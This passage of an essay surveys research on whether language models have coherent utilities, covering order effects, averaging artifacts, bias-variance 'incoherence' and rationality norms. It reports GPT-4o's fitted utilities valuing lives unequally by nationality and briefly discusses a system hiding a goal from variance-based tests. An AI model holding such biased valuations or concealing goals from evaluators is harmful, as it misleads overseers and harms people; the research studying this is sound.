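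They then looked for utilities that fitted the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for wavering. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ should then be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to convert the gap between the utilities into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model would be expected to pick the first about 73% of the time.

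Mazeika and colleagues compared several scores with each model's result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge they used to measure capability.

| Property | How they scored it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How confidently the model picks one outcome over another | Higher in more capable models |
| Transitivity | How often three outcomes form a circle | Under 1% in the largest models |
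| Expected utility | The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability | Smaller in more capable models |
| Utility maximisation | How often the model, answering an open question, names the option with the highest fitted utility | Over 60% of the time in the largest models |

The transitivity result is striking, since random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The fitted utilities also pass a version of Dennett's test for a real pattern, because they are a much shorter description than a list of the choices. The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, and a thousand numbers predict most of the choices between them.

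The completeness score measures how confidently a model chooses, which is not what the completeness axiom requires. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences, even though it wouldn't choose either one confidently. Also, a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap.

The expected-utility score also differs from a test of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. In their theorem, the spacing between utilities comes from choices between gambles, whereas this method infers it from how often the model switches between the same two options. An agent that never switched could satisfy all four axioms, yet its choices would give this method no reliable way to estimate the spacing. The rough agreement between the two kinds of spacing in capable models is therefore interesting, but the test does not directly check independence or continuity.

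Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense" and that some of the values are alarming. They calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on its choices between different numbers of lives in different countries.

### When the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, and it favoured some over others, as before. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

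This doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless, since guesses would not have favoured the same countries. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so they did not directly test the figure of ten lives to one. But their result does show that GPT-4o has two conflicting dispositions, and the fitted utilities describe only one.

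Mazeika and colleagues also report an answer that depends on format. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. They infer that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference. They average over the two orders to record such cases as ties, and the resulting utilities predict other choices better.

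The example fits a preferential gap just as well. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it kept answering "A" at $3,100 and at $4,000, it would resemble the collector who still has no preference between the egg and the album after someone adds a dollar. The example doesn't include the sums in between. Averaging records a tie in both cases, so preferences with gaps would look complete.

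The fitted utilities are fairly stable in other ways. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and option labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed. But two sets of utilities can agree closely overall while many individual choices differ, and other researchers have found large changes in individual answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tried four ways of asking OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several, and found shifts of 69 to 100 percentage points. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and then surveyed them. When the answers were listed in reverse order, the training usually seemed to have moved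 the models in the opposite direction.

### Making a ranking by averaging

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging hides this kind of instability. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or not hurting people, and asked which violation was worse. The study covered seven principles, which make 21 pairs. They used six sets of stories and presented each set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly.

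In 36 of the 60 sets, the seven principles could be ranked so that the model always gave the higher-ranked option a probability of at least one half. If the model's preference in each choice were random, only about one set in 400 would fit such a ranking. But only 8 sets met a stricter threshold of at least 0.9, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may be small, because reversing one close comparison is enough to change a ranking. Others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

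When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

A small example shows how this can happen. The numbers are the probabilities that a model judges the first option worse than the second.

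| Comparison | Stories in one order | Stories in the other order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B against C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A against C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first order, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second order, it reverses all three judgments. The averages give a consistent ranking of A, B and C, although the model's judgments don't follow that ranking in either order.

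Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over orders, so their low rate of circles may be partly due to this effect. We can't tell how much without the unaveraged choices. Wasson and colleagues had every model answer without reasoning first, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

Models are more coherent when the options are described with numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered models investments described by an average return and a measure of risk. The models' choices were transitive, or nearly so. This is an easier test, because any fixed formula that turns the two numbers into a score will produce a transitive ranking. Still, changing an option's place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model favoured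 one of the other two.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms on models that reason before they answer. For continuity and independence, however, the researchers told the models to act as if they wanted to maximise money, so a model that passes has followed an instruction and done the arithmetic correctly without revealing a preference of its own. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that one stable utility, measured in dollars, could not reproduce the numbers that models give when they judge goods with prices attached.

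### Whose preferences are they?

Most of these experiments ask each question in a new conversation, and the model remembers nothing from the previous ones. One choice can't be circular, so circular preferences appear only when researchers combine the choices from many conversations, much as a majority can have circular preferences when no individual voter does.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Every model still showed irregularities when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

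Their test requires more than the absence of circles. If a model picks $x$ over $y$ 70% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 80% of the time, it should pick $x$ over $z$ at least 80% of the time. Choices follow this rule if they come from a single utility function with the same noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between outcomes, so their method can fit some choices that break this rule, but not a circle like the one with the athlete.

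Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is a "parliament of thoughts", in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings. Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the dilemmas about the car, the effective number of rankings ran from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B when the model compared the populations of cities. A city has only one population, so several rankings can reflect patchy knowledge rather than several sets of values. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether their models' choices could come from any mixture of consistent rankings, and only 13 of the 60 sets of choices could.

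The agent could also be the character that a model plays. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. If an agent is identified by its preferences, a program that can produce all of these is not a single agent. The character is a better candidate, and for most users it is the standard assistant. The assistant's conversations can then count as evidence about one set of preferences, provided that it is the same character in all of them. If an assistant changes its moral ranking when someone swaps two stories, we have some reason to doubt that it is.

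Circular choices could cost money even if no single agent makes them. Buchanan and Foster point out that a trader could exploit such choices to take money from whoever entrusted it to the model. If a firm let a thousand separate conversations trade from one account, for example, the firm would bear the loss.

### Preferences that motivate nothing

Rewording a question changes people's answers too, as in the disease case, but much of their other behavior shows that they want to save lives. Do a language model's fitted utilities predict anything besides more answers of the same kind?

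Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

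The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written with an added plea to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it. The prize did have some effect. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries whose prompt promised no funding.

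We would want a translator to work equally well for every charity, and these models may do so because their makers trained them to. But if a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't affect how hard it works to bring them about, we have less reason to call the ranking a set of goals.

A high coherence score is good evidence that we can predict a model's answers to new questions of the same kind, but weak evidence that the model will pursue the outcomes it ranks highly. A model could get a perfect score for transitivity by ranking mountains by height, which doesn't require it to pursue anything. A low score wouldn't prove that a model isn't an agent either, since Mr. S. is an agent despite his circular preferences. To judge whether a model is an agent, we would need to know how it behaves when it has a task, obstacles and more than one way round them, and we can't learn that from its choices between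 A and B.

### The "hot mess"

Another measure of incoherence does look at tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. If a model always answers 12, its average squared error is 4, and all of it is bias. If a model answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time, its average squared error is also 4, but its average answer is right, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For some tasks they used other measures of error, but still split the error into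 bias and variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Combining several attempts or allowing more reasoning reduced the incoherence.

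This property is independent of the preference axioms. If Mr. S. makes the same three circular choices every time, his choices have no variance, but they violate transitivity. The mouse on the icy floor chooses the right-hand square every time but ends up on the left a quarter of the time, so its results vary even though nothing is wrong with its preferences. Bias also doesn't prove that a model has a goal, since a model that always gives the wrong date for a battle may just have learned the wrong date.

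The score can also rise while a model becomes steadier. If a model's squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and its variance falls from 10 to 3, it makes fewer errors and varies less, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results support this for long, difficult tasks of the kinds they tested. But they measured error against the answers they wanted the models to give. A system with its own goal might pursue it in different ways on different occasions, and we could not detect that goal from its variance on someone else's test.

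### What holds an agent together

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that finding internal states in a model that represent goals, and processes that work out how to achieve them, would not be enough to show that it is an agent. If we attribute goals only because they make sense of behaviour, as Dennett does, then any system with goals has some coherence, because its behaviour must have a pattern to make sense of. But if goals are real internal states, a system could have many of them and keep working against itself.

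Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. If the guest gives up food for respect at one moment and respect for food at the next, they may end up with neither, however cleverly they plan each step. So Shea thinks agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep the balance between their goals fairly stable. Agency comes in degrees, which depend partly on how sophisticated these mechanisms are. More complex ways of choosing create more opportunities for self-defeating behaviour, which is why people, who are sophisticated agents, are so often incoherent.

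This demand is looser than the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and more useful here because it raises the question of what makes a model's choices coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. That is evidence of something inside the model that corresponds to the ranking, but not yet of a mechanism that detects when two choices conflict and corrects one of them. An assistant that recorded its earlier choices and checked new ones against them would have a simple mechanism of this kind, as does the collector who remembers what she turned down.

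### Irrational, or not the sort of thing that can be?

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model is more like a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, or a toaster. They call a toaster *arational*, meaning neither rational nor irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it.

Their answer depends on how a model's makers trained it. They assume that a model's internal states can represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't one. A model trained only to predict text is supposed to match the text, which contains many contradictions. If it represents something false because that helps it predict, it is working as it should. On their view, it therefore has no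 beliefs, and norms of coherence do not apply to it. But if its makers also train it to be truthful, its states are supposed to be true as well. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the model ought to avoid them.

Hofweber and colleagues extend this to degrees of belief. They look at how likely a model is to say yes or no when someone asks whether $p$ is the case, and define its credence as

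$$cr(p)=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

For example, suppose a model says yes to $p$ with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.2, and otherwise avoids the question. Its credence in $p$ is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If its credence in not-$p$ is 0.5, the two add up to 1.25, which breaks the laws of probability. We can measure how far these credences are from the truth by adding the squares of their errors, which gives 0.3125 if $p$ is true and 0.8125 if it is false. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375 would give 0.28125 and 0.78125, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. James Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability can always be improved in this way. Anything that aims at truth therefore has a reason to avoid them, even if no one offers it a bet.

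It is less clear that training can turn a standard into an obligation. A calculator is also supposed to give true answers, but when it fails we call it faulty rather than irrational. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a calculator has no beliefs, but their argument would then depend heavily on the claim that a model's states represent the world, which they assume without trying to prove.

Even a truthful assistant first learned to predict incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues note that when it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be truthful, or it may be correctly predicting the kind of text it was first trained on. To tell which, researchers would have to control how consistent the training text was.

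The argument also covers only beliefs, since Hofweber and colleagues leave desires and intentions for later. It is hard to see how the aim of truth could settle what a model should prefer. Training for truthfulness may give an assistant a reason not to believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, but no reason to rank a kayak above or below a horse.
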